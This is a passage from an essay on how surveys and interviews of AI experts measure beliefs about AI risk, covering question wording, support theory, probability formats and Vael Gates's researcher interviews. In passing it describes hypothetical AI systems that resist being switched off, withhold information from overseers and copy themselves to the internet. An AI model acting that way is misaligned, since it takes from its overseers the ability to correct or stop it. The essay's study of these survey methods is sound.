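People could lose control of an advanced AI only if AI had advanced, so every extinction caused by loss of control is also caused by AI advances. Not every extinction caused by AI advances would involve loss of control, because terrorists might cause one with an AI system that works exactly as they intend. Loss of control therefore can't be the more probable of the two, and a person who gave 5% for AI advances and 10% for loss of control would be contradicting themselves. No respondent did this, because each saw only one of the questions. But the groups were random samples of the same population, so if everyone's beliefs were coherent, the loss-of-control group should have given the same or lower figures.

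The difference is probably not due to chance. The gap between the means is 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error, and it was in the same direction in 2022. But the medians make the gap look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median a lot. Here the median doubled from 5% to 10% when the share of people who answered at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%.

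Adding a 100-year limit made little difference, which is coherent, since extinction within a century can't be more likely than extinction at any time. Respondents either expected most of the danger to come within those 100 years or paid little attention to the limit.

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, may explain the higher figure for loss of control. Ordinary probability theory assigns probabilities to events, however people describe them, whereas support theory models how people judge descriptions of events. Each description A has support s(A), which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Breaking a description into its parts, called unpacking, tends to increase support because the parts remind people of possibilities that the general description did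 not. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose "AI advances cause extinction" has a support of 5 in Ruth's mind, and "humanity survives AI" has 95. Asked about AI advances, she says 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. Asked instead about "inability to control AI", she thinks of films and of the argument that a machine might resist being switched off, so extinction from that cause has a support of 10, and she says 10 / (10 + 95), or roughly 10%. Like the respondents in Zaller and Feldman's model, she answers from whatever comes to mind.

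The inequality requires only that the parts together have at least as much support as the whole. In the ESPAI, one part by itself seems to have had more support than the whole, so its description must have brought a good deal more to mind. Similarly, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Adding a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, even though it makes the event less probable.

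Another possible, more mundane explanation is that some respondents understood the question to mean "if we can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" That probability could reasonably be much higher, since it assumes that control has been lost. To distinguish the two explanations, the organisers could ask one group separately about loss of control, deliberate misuse and all other causes, and ask another group only for the total. Support theory predicts that the separate answers would add up to more than the total. If the higher figure came from the misreading, it should disappear when the question is reworded as "that humans lose control of AI and this leads to extinction".

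Another ESPAI question fits support theory, though it doesn't prove it. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, against 16.2% for the plain question about AI advances. One would expect the reverse, because "extremely bad" could include other disasters, and the danger is probably greater if such machines definitely exist. According to support theory, listing the four other outcomes makes each of them easier to imagine, which leaves less probability for the worst. But the gap may also arise because dividing 100% among five outcomes is a different task from writing one number.

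Support theory could also help explain the gap between tasks and occupations. Full automation fails if even one job isn't automated, so asking about surgeons, AI researchers and the job hardest to automate unpacks the ways it could fail. Suppose a respondent begins with equal support for success and failure by some future year, and the list of jobs triples the support for failure. The judged chance of full automation by that year then falls from 50% to 25%, and the date at which it reaches 50% moves later.

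The survey also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave examples of such research. Half of the respondents saw an additional example about bias in AI models, which made no detectable difference to their answers. By contrast, asking for odds of "1 in X" instead of a percentage can change an estimate by several orders of magnitude.

### Three futures and no option below them

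The Forecasting Research Institute, which published the results of the XPT, also runs LEAP. Since mid-2025 it has sent regular sets of questions to more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI industry professionals and AI policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three sets. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth set, which for the first time repeated a question from the first set. The panel can also test its members' accuracy, because many of its questions will eventually have undisputed answers.

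One of the first questions described three possible futures for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can write a song as good as a record label's, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. The moderate one falls between these two. The question and the three descriptions took up three and a half pages.

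Bouchard (2025) criticised this question in detail on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, as did the pseudonymous titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Bouchard objected that even the slowest option, the slow future, contained a great deal of progress. A respondent who expected AI to stagnate would have to choose the same option as one who expected robots to load dishwashers. The options might also anchor respondents, who could take the middle one as a typical forecast and the slow one as the most pessimistic view a sensible person could hold. Bouchard would have made the lowest option a future with little or no progress.

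Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied in the discussion that respondents were choosing the future that would be the "best match", so "slow" also covered anything slower. The team had wanted one short question about the middle of the range, and other questions allowed more extreme answers. More options would have lengthened an already long survey, and longer surveys get lower-quality answers. Murphy added that some people thought the slow future had already arrived in 2025.

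Asking for the "best match" lets someone who expects stagnation choose the slow option, but anyone reading the results will assume that this person expects half of all day-long programming jobs to go to machines. The wording doesn't prevent anchoring either. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the answers showed no sign of a large effect, since respondents had given the slow option 28%, which suggested that most of them did not see it as a wildly high minimum. Bouchard replied that nobody can judge the effect of a wording from a single version. The ESPAI's organisers would not have discovered the gap between tasks and occupations if they had asked only about tasks. Tereick agreed that the question could have included an option for progress slower than all three futures.

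Bouchard's complaint about the design holds however AI develops, but the accompanying forecast looks less plausible now. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of the slow future's capabilities arriving by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. One of Bouchard's main examples was household robots, which the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect until 2032. In programming, progress soon outpaced the LEAP panel's own forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in a later set of questions expected the best AI system to score 33% on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

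### Votes mistaken for probabilities

The question had a more basic problem. It asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each future, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each future was. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", and the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Bouchard explained the difference with an election. A forecaster may predict that a candidate will win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The predicted share does not show how sure the forecaster is. The same confusion would arise if researchers asked what percentage of volcanologists would say in 2050 that a particular volcano had erupted. Nearly all will say so if it has, and almost none if it hasn't, so someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might answer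 100%.

titotal found three different questions in the report. The text described the results as if the team had asked for the probability of rapid progress. A footnote said that respondents had given the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". The question that respondents actually saw asked for the percentage of panelists who would do so. Even a perfectly logical respondent would give different answers to these three questions.

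Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert expects 85% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 20% to say so even if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what counts as rapid. These are roughly the numbers in one of titotal's examples. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case, so the expert's 23% is not the best answer under either rule.

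The error can be larger in the other direction. An expert who had the same view of the panel but answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 5% likely, since 0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 20% is about 23%. A vote share equals the probability only if the panel will be unanimous and right, or if its mistakes cancel out.

Few respondents would have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. Many probably gave their own probability instead, as David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he did. So the published 23% mixes, in unknown proportions, probabilities from people who misread the question and vote shares from people who understood it.

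Murphy first defended reporting the figures as probabilities, arguing that the panel's collective judgement would be a reasonable guide to the truth, but agreed to add the missing words "best match". After further argument, the institute corrected the report and its own forum post in early December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid future. The correction makes the description accurate, but it doesn't show which question people thought they were answering.

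The institute had a good reason for asking about votes. In 2030, people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a direct forecast of rapid progress, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, another member of the team, added that the method helps with stubborn experts. Even if Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is useful to know what he expects the others to say. Another commenter pointed out that researchers often ask what other people think to get franker answers, which might help someone like Ruth who is afraid of seeming flippant. Karger also argued that the error did little damage to the report as a whole, because each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the error affected only one of 18 questions, though that question was one of the few about the overall pace of AI and the one readers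 were most likely to quote.

titotal suggested asking for both. The survey could first ask how likely the expert thinks each future is, and then ask how likely the panel is to choose it, or how many panelists would choose it if it happened. The first answer is the expert's own opinion, and the others can be scored in 2030. If the answers differ, the team can see how much the expert trusts the panel.

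### Writing and testing several versions

These cases suggest starting a survey of this kind by writing down, in one sentence, the claim that the answers should support, and checking that the question asks for exactly that. If the sentence is "experts think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress", the question has to ask for a probability. Doing this before the survey would probably have exposed LEAP's problem.

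The organisers can then write at least two versions of each important question. The versions should differ in only one respect, such as "tasks" or "occupations", with or without examples, or with or without a time limit. If they differ in four, as the ESPAI's questions about automation did, no one will be able to tell which difference caused a gap in the answers. Logically related versions are especially useful, because some combinations of answers are then wrong whatever happens. The loss-of-control question revealed a problem because the outcome it described could not be more probable than the one in the general question. Any list of scenarios should include one with almost no change, and an option for people who think none of them fits.

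Before the survey goes out, a few people like the intended respondents should answer it while thinking aloud. The ESPAI's organisers do this, which is how they learned that some people read "occupations" as physical work. Asking testers to restate each question in their own words, especially a long one, would also help to catch people who give a probability instead of a vote share. If testing reveals a flaw in a question from an earlier round, changing it for everyone would spoil comparisons over time. The organisers can instead give the old wording to some respondents and the new one to the rest, as Grace and colleagues did when they added the example about bias.

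A computer should randomly assign each person a version. If answers are as spread out as those to the ESPAI's extinction questions, the survey needs about a thousand people per version to detect a gap of three percentage points between two means. A panel of 300 experts, split in half, could reliably detect only gaps of about eight points or more. Smaller panels should therefore test one or two important wordings and accept that they will miss small effects.

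Finally, the report should give the exact wording of every version, the number of people who saw it, and the median, mean and spread of their answers. An average across versions can be a useful summary only if the separate results appear next to it. For human-level machines, that would mean printing 17 and 34 years beside the combined date of 2047, with the date for occupations in the same table.

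## Choosing how respondents give small probabilities

The mean answer varied by a few percentage points across the ESPAI's extinction questions, but how respondents have to express their number can matter far more. Alongside the XPT in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates, most of them British or American, to estimate some of the same risks as percentages. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

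The institute then went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Next, it asked them to estimate each risk by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Human extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | The same as odds | Median when asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
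|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. By comparison, Rethink Priorities (2024) reported that when it had earlier surveyed Americans on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%. That median is more than seven times the institute's 2%, which would normally count as a serious disagreement between polls.

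AI's share of the total risk changed little, though. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. This comparison is rough because the medians come from separate questions, but respondents seem to have had some idea of AI's share of the risk and very little idea of how large the total risk is.

### Separating the format from the examples

The follow-up changed the format from percentages to odds and added the examples, so either change or both could have caused the drop. Its respondents had also answered the questions before and may have guessed, like Orne's students, that the researchers expected a change.

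Commenters disagreed about the cause in the forum discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the XPT results. One blamed the format, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another suspected the examples. To test this, they proposed showing some people the same rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and showing others odds for common events only, the rarest being a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

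A full test would randomly assign respondents to four groups and have each person answer only once. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in "1 in X" odds, and one group in each pair would see the examples. If the format is responsible, both odds groups will give tiny answers. If the examples are responsible, both groups that saw them will. If only the odds group that saw the examples gives tiny answers, the effect requires both. A fifth group could answer in odds and see only common events as examples, as the commenter suggested. The researchers should compare medians or the logarithms of the answers, because a mean of raw probabilities depends almost entirely on the few people who write 30% or 50%.

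The institute has done part of this. Karger, its research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the team had gone back to the public with a list that left out the lowest probabilities. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. These people's answers depended a good deal on the examples and were not really estimates. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything on the list, in which case a different list would have produced a different number from the same opinion.

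### Why the number moves

Anchoring happens even when the number is obviously irrelevant. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen and adjust it until it seems plausible, and so usually stop too early.

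The wider the range of answers respondents find plausible, the more their starting point affects their answer. Suppose Ruth finds any probability of extinction between 1 in a billion and 5% believable. If she starts at 50% and works down, she stops near 5%. If she starts from a newborn's chance of becoming president, which is already within her range, she has no reason to adjust it.

A percentage scale gives people starting points even without examples. Most percentages people see in daily life lie between about 5% and 95%, so a single-digit figure already sounds small. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. By Karger's account, she said she was an optimist and would lean towards a low risk, then put it at about 15%.

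Many people also round to whole percentages. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can then write only 0% or 1%, and 1% is 10,000 times too high. But rounding can't be the full explanation, because people did write small decimals in the institute's first survey. The public's median for AI-caused extinction was 0.001% by 2030 and 1% by 2050, a thousand times higher. Perhaps many of them went straight from "practically impossible" to the smallest ordinary percentage.

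Rounding can also make a median seem more stable than it is. In the 2023 ESPAI, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 37.8% gave at least 10%. So one in five gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and presumably most of them wrote exactly 5%. Almost 8% of all respondents could have moved from that group to an answer below 5% without changing the median. When several subgroups all have a median of 5%, part of the agreement may come from 5% being a popular answer.

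Some people write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI systems could have experiences, told respondents that 50% meant "equally likely as unlikely". Such an instruction may help, but readers still can't tell whether someone who answered 50% thought the chances were even or had no idea. If one respondent in ten writes 50% to mean "no idea" and everyone else writes 1%, the mean is 5.9%, while the median stays at 1%. A separate "no idea" box would remove most of this problem and is easy to add.

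### Are experts open to the same effect?

The public's first answers were close to those of the experts and superforecasters. Karger said it should give people pause that these respondents lowered their estimates so much after seeing some examples.

An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. In their paper on the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues accept that something similar "might apply at some scale" to their respondents, though they think expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so more examples of risks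 seemed unlikely to lower respondents' estimates radically.

That last argument is weak. Thinking about AI for years doesn't give people practice in telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000,000. The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about a risk spend more time thinking about it. Quantitative training doesn't prevent confusion either. When the ESPAI asked for a number of years, some of these researchers entered a calendar year, such as 2033. Grace says one of the main concerns about the survey is that "5%" might stand for something like 0.01% or 0.000001%.

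A critic in the forum discussion accepted that the format would affect experts less than the public, and superforecasters less still, but pointed out that a drop of nearly six powers of ten leaves room for large effects on both groups. If odds and examples lowered the experts' answers by four powers of ten and the superforecasters' by three, both of the institute's expectations would be right. The experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000. The two groups' answers, which were eight times apart as percentages, would then nearly agree, so part of the well-known gap between them might depend on the format.

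The percentage format did not keep the tournament's superforecasters from giving tiny probabilities. Excluding zeros, their highest estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest. The data are less reassuring about the 29 AI experts, who mostly answered between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Their median for extinction by 2030 was only 0.02%, so they could use small percentages. But the public could too, and its answers for 2100 still fell sharply.

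In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the examples on superforecasters or experts, and no test on either group seems to have been published by late 2026. The experiment would not need many people. If answers have a standard deviation of three powers of ten, a panel of 300 experts, about the size of LEAP, split into two halves would reliably detect an effect of one power of ten, and 60 superforecasters split the same way would detect an effect of slightly more than two. Until somebody runs the experiment, the claim that experts are much less affected is a plausible guess.

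### Logarithmic scales and known risks

A logarithmic scale gives every power of ten the same amount of space, so 1 in 10 is as far from 1 in 100 as 1 in a million is from 1 in 10 million. An interviewer can apply the same idea in conversation by first asking which two powers of ten the chance lies between, then narrowing it down. The main advantage is that rounding can cause the same proportional error anywhere on the scale. Rounding to the nearest power of ten changes an answer by a factor of about three at most, while rounding one in a million up to 1% changes it by a factor of 10,000.

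But the designer of a logarithmic scale has to choose where it ends, and that choice affects the answers. If the scale runs from certainty to 1 in a billion, its midpoint is about 1 in 30,000, and a respondent with no idea may settle there instead of at 50%. It also squeezes everything from 10% to 100% into a ninth of its length, which leaves little room to distinguish 40% from 80%. A scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) gives more room to probabilities near 0% and 100%, but puts 50% back in the middle. Neither scale has a place for zero, so respondents need a separate box for "impossible".

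Using words instead of numbers can cause misunderstanding. In their work on the value of precise forecasts, Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe a phrase in a military assessment that President Kennedy took to mean favourable odds. Gray, who wrote the phrase, later said it could mean "not too good".

Comparisons with known risks give people some sense of what small numbers mean. During their interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000. Her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20, and her second by a factor of 1.4. The example helped because she had a reason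 to rank stings above lightning. Karger stressed that nobody knows whether such examples help on average.

Researchers can test which ways of asking for small probabilities produce accurate answers by using questions about deaths from stings, lightning and falling fridges, for which statistics exist. They can't check forecasts of extinction this way. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback". In 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment for the Forecasting Research Institute on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability. After the experiment had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up.

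A method that works on questions about lightning may not work on questions about AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction by AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to estimate its odds by induction. Karger suggests intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time, when past records are less of a guide. If a method still works on those, there is a little more reason to trust it on questions with no records at all, though that would still be a long extrapolation.

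Any list of examples will influence the answers, so it should cover the whole range evenly, and different respondents should see different lists. If the answers vary with the list, the survey has measured the effect of the method more than beliefs about extinction. Asking only for a ranking reduces this influence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has declined to give a number for AI extinction but considers it less likely than extinction by asteroid, which would put it under one in a million this century. That comparison is more informative than an answer of "1%" from someone who rounds.

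### Chains of conditional questions

Researchers can also avoid small numbers by splitting an unlikely event into steps. Ruth might give an 80% chance that AI will match people at every task by 2100, a 20% chance that such systems would then pursue aims nobody wanted, a 10% chance that people would fail to stop them, and a 30% chance that this would kill everyone. She can think about each of these numbers, and together they give 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48%, about a tenth of her original 5%. Comparing steps can also show where she disagrees with a colleague who says 10%.

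However, the number of steps strongly affects the result. People who are unsure tend to avoid figures close to 100%, so adding steps usually lowers the total. Six steps at 50% each multiply to 1.6%, while ten multiply to about 0.1%. A chain also covers only one route to extinction, so the survey has to ask about the other routes and add their probabilities. Respondents may also forget that each question assumes the earlier steps have happened. For example, if they doubt the systems will exist, they may give a lower probability that people fail to stop them.

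Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a related method called conditional trees. Researchers interview experts to come up with questions about events whose outcomes would change an estimate of AI risk. Forecasters then estimate how likely extinction would be if each event happened. Because the events would come sooner than extinction, forecasters can at least learn whether they predicted the events correctly.

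### Checking answers against each other

Coherence checks compare answers from one person that have to be consistent, such as the probabilities of extinction by 2050 and by 2100. If respondents assign each extinction scenario to a single main cause, their probabilities for the separate causes, including "anything else", have to add up to their total probability of extinction.

Conditional answers allow a finer check of whether small probabilities are consistent. In a later project at the institute, a group of forecasters sceptical about AI risk put extinction by 2100 at 0.1%. They gave about a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent body would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off, and said such a finding would raise their extinction estimate to 1%. Their estimate without the finding, r, must therefore satisfy 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × r = 0.1%, so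 r is about 0.09%. If they had said that the absence of a finding would lower their estimate to 0.02%, at least one of the four figures would have been wrong.

Software can run these checks during the survey and state what the answers imply: "You gave 1% for all biological disasters and 0.8% for natural pandemics, so you think natural pandemics are 80% of the biological risk." People can often judge a statement like that more easily than either number.

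But coherent answers can still be badly wrong. The public's medians were coherent in both of the institute's surveys, since the figure for AI was below the figure for all causes each time. Comparing the two formats, however, showed that the answers were at least 600,000 times apart, so at least one set had to be wrong by a factor of several hundred or more.

### Showing respondents that their answers disagree

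A survey can make that comparison for each person by asking for a percentage on one page and for "1 in X" several pages later. If an expert writes 5% and then 1 in a million, the software can explain that 5% is 1 in 20, so the two answers differ by a factor of 50,000, and ask which is closer to what the expert thinks. Letting the expert resolve the conflict is a great advantage. The comparison also identifies people whose two answers already agree, and their numbers deserve more trust.

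Showing Ruth the mismatch is itself an intervention. She learns that the researchers doubt her first answer, and she may defend it out of pride or drop it out of embarrassment. She may also split the difference and settle on a figure she gave in neither format, such as 1 in 4,500, the approximate midpoint of her two answers on a logarithmic scale. Neutral wording can't remove these pressures. Her final figure may be her most considered one, but researchers can't treat it as a record of what she thought when she opened the survey.

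The organisers should therefore store the first two answers before showing the comparison, and publish them separately from the revised one. Half of the respondents should get the odds question first, because the first answer may anchor the second. A randomly chosen group should never see the comparison but should still have a chance to revise their answers, so that the organisers can tell how much of the change comes from the comparison and how much from being asked to think again. In a repeated survey such as LEAP, that group should not see the comparison in later rounds either. Otherwise, a fall in the panel's average could be due to respondents having seen the comparison in an earlier round.

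## Interviewing without arguing the case

In an interview, a researcher can ask why an expert puts the risk at 5% and rephrase a question the expert has misread. But the researcher can also talk the expert into saying 8%. This is an example of an interviewer effect, a difference in answers caused by who is asking or how they behave. Readers can look for one only if they can see what the interviewer said.

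Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and early March 2022, and 83 of them agreed to let Gates publish anonymised transcripts. Gates's team also published the questions and a long analysis with a list of its weaknesses, so readers can follow how the interviewer's side of the conversation affected the results.

### How the conversations went

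Gates invited people by cold email. The team chose 92 at random from researchers with papers at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. The email offered payment for a study of how AI researchers "perceive AI and the future of the field". It gave two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about the attitudes recipients would like their colleagues to have. In a talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) said the email left out the risks of advanced AI "to avoid biasing the sample".

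As Gates remembered it, fewer than 5% of the conference authors usually replied, and those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time, wanted to help or wanted the money. The vague invitation and the payment probably reduced selection by topic. But sociable people who want to help resemble Orne's "good subjects", and they may be easier to persuade than the colleagues who didn't reply.

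The interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with open questions about what excited and worried people most about AI, and what the world would look like in at least 50 years. Gates then asked three core questions, making a short case before each one.

Gates asked whether there would ever be AI systems able to replace all current human jobs, and if so when. For this question, Gates described ten years of rapid progress, up to the language model GPT-3, and listed things that might keep it going, such as investment, competition between nations, new talent and better hardware. Gates also allowed that progress might hit a limit and need a new approach.

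The next question was about the alignment problem. Gates asked the researcher to imagine telling an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, and explained that nobody knows how to turn such wishes into mathematics. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the claim that very intelligent systems will pursue goals that aren't exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

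In the last core question, the AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down, so it sends them a memo that leaves out information. Gates asked about the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off, and that this is also dangerous. This argument from instrumental incentives is the one that took Ruth from 1% to 5%.

Both arguments claim that AI systems will behave in a certain way and that this behaviour is dangerous, and a person can accept one claim without the other. When Gates asked the audience at the Stanford talk the same questions, one person typed, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger." A coder who has to mark that answer "valid" or "invalid" will lose either the agreement or the doubt.

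Gates had no matching script for the other side, and often answered objections. When researchers said that people could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that it might foresee this and copy itself to the internet. When they said that machines could never have human creativity, Gates pointed out that evolution had produced it. Gates believed in the danger, and told the Stanford audience that there was "a very good possibility that we'll die early from AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person).

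Gates had to explain some things, because only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment and, according to Gates, very few knew the details of either argument. Most of them therefore had no earlier opinion for the interview to record. Gates instead recorded how researchers reacted when someone friendly who believed the arguments explained them and answered objections. Those reactions are worth knowing, but they are not the same as what the profession thought in January 2022.

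### What a "lasting effect" might have been

Of the 58 interviewees whose answers are on record, 24 (41%) said they had changed their mind about something during the conversation. On 29 July, five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees to ask if they would share their transcripts and to ask two yes-or-no questions. The other 11 had already agreed to share theirs. Of the 82 people who answered the questions, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

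Those are large numbers for a single conversation with a stranger. They are also hard to interpret, partly because a "lasting effect" could be a change in either direction. An expert would say yes whether they came away more worried about AI or thinking the case for worry was weaker than they had supposed. Among the 47 respondents who had called the alignment argument valid at some point, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the other 35. The groups are small enough for the difference to be chance, but the results don't suggest that a lasting effect usually meant agreeing with Gates. The team interpreted them to mean that even unconvinced people had found the discussion interesting.

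Nineteen people who had told Gates they had not changed their mind later answered the follow-up email, and seven of them reported a lasting effect. Perhaps they had learned a new argument or just remembered the conversation. People who said they had changed their mind were much more likely to report a lasting effect later, with a rank correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions. The team concluded that asking people whether they have changed their mind is a useful test of whether a conversation has worked. That may be right, but the correlation could also exist because some people gave polite answers both times.

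It is just as unclear how much of the effect came from the interview. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thought this might have made people feel that the world was unstable. In April and May, companies announced several new AI models, including PaLM, Gato and DALL-E 2, and forecasters on Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for a weak form of general AI to 2030. A researcher who took AI risk more seriously in July than in February had good reasons unrelated to Gates, and there was no comparison group of similar researchers he had not interviewed. Respondents to the email had to work out for themselves what they would have believed without the interview, which is very difficult.

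Gates also sent reading material to at least some people afterwards. This is documented for 11 researchers, whose transcripts Gates released first and who seem to be the same 11 who did not get the July email. If the other 86 received the material too, some of the lasting effects may have come from an article.

The email did not ask what the new actions were, so they could range from reading a paper to starting a project. The 13 people who had said in the interview that they might be interested in alignment research reported no new actions. The 12 people who did report new actions had either said no to alignment research or had no answer on record. Wood and colleagues found that asking people about their intentions sometimes nudges them into acting. There is no sign of that here, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

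### Questions that sceptics did not get

Gates did not ask everyone whether they had changed their minds. The question became standard only in later interviews, and Gates often skipped it with people who seemed very unlikely to have done so, especially if they seemed frustrated. If none of the 39 people without an answer changed their minds, the true share who did is 25% rather than 41%.

Gates also tended not to ask people about working on alignment if they thought that advanced AI would never arrive or rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. Only 55 of the 97 people have an answer to this question. The 13 who were interested are 24% of those 55 but 13% of all 97.

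Skipping questions can even make two answers look related when they aren't. Among the 50 people who answered questions about both the alignment argument and their interest in alignment research, 32% of those who called the argument valid and 31% of those who did not were interested in such research or already doing it. Among everyone interviewed, the figures were 21% and 10%. That gap came from Gates's decisions about whom to ask, which left two thirds of the people who had not called the argument valid without a recorded answer about their interest, compared with one third of those who had.

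Any good conversationalist would make these considerate decisions. An interviewer who wants to measure something can be just as considerate by telling people at the start that some questions may not suit them and that they can say "pass". Interviewees then decide for themselves which questions to skip, and the researchers can count the refusals.

### Counting who accepted an argument

To turn the transcripts into numbers, the team tagged what people said. One person, who had not conducted the interviews, did most of the tagging, and Gates helped and sometimes made corrections. Neither worked blind, and Gates did not check every tag. The team counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, even if they said something different at another time.

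| Argument | Gave some answer | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point | Never called it invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 95 | 55 (58%) | 58 (61%) | 37 (39%) |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 (60%) | 51 (56%) | 40 (44%) |

By the team's rule, 55 of 95 researchers accepted the alignment argument. But 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 called it both valid and invalid. A stricter rule that counted only researchers who accepted the argument and never called it invalid would give at most 37 of 95. The same transcripts can therefore support the headline "most AI researchers accept the alignment argument" or "most don't".

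The "ever said valid" rule is particularly risky when the interviewer is arguing for one side. The longer Gates discussed an objection, the more chances a researcher had to say something like "fair enough, that's valid", and a single concession outweighed everything else the person said. The strict rule has the opposite fault, because someone who began as a sceptic and was completely persuaded would count as a rejection. Asking everyone at the end for their current view of each claim, and coding that answer separately from the discussion, would avoid both problems.

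Some of the people who gave two different answers may have changed their minds during their interviews with Gates. Thirty researchers said at some point that advanced AI would never happen, and nine of them also gave a date for it. The team checked four of the nine and found that they gave the date after saying "never", which suggests that the conversation changed their minds. But four of the nine gave dates more than 200 years away, and for them "never" may have been a loose way of saying that.

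The transcripts are public, so two coders who don't know the project's aims could settle part of this now. They could mark, in order, each statement for or against an argument, along with what Gates had said just before it. If statements in favour cluster after Gates's replies, Gates was probably changing people's views. If they are spread evenly, people were more likely thinking aloud, with mixed feelings about the question, like Zaller and Feldman's teacher.

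### Should an interview also recruit?

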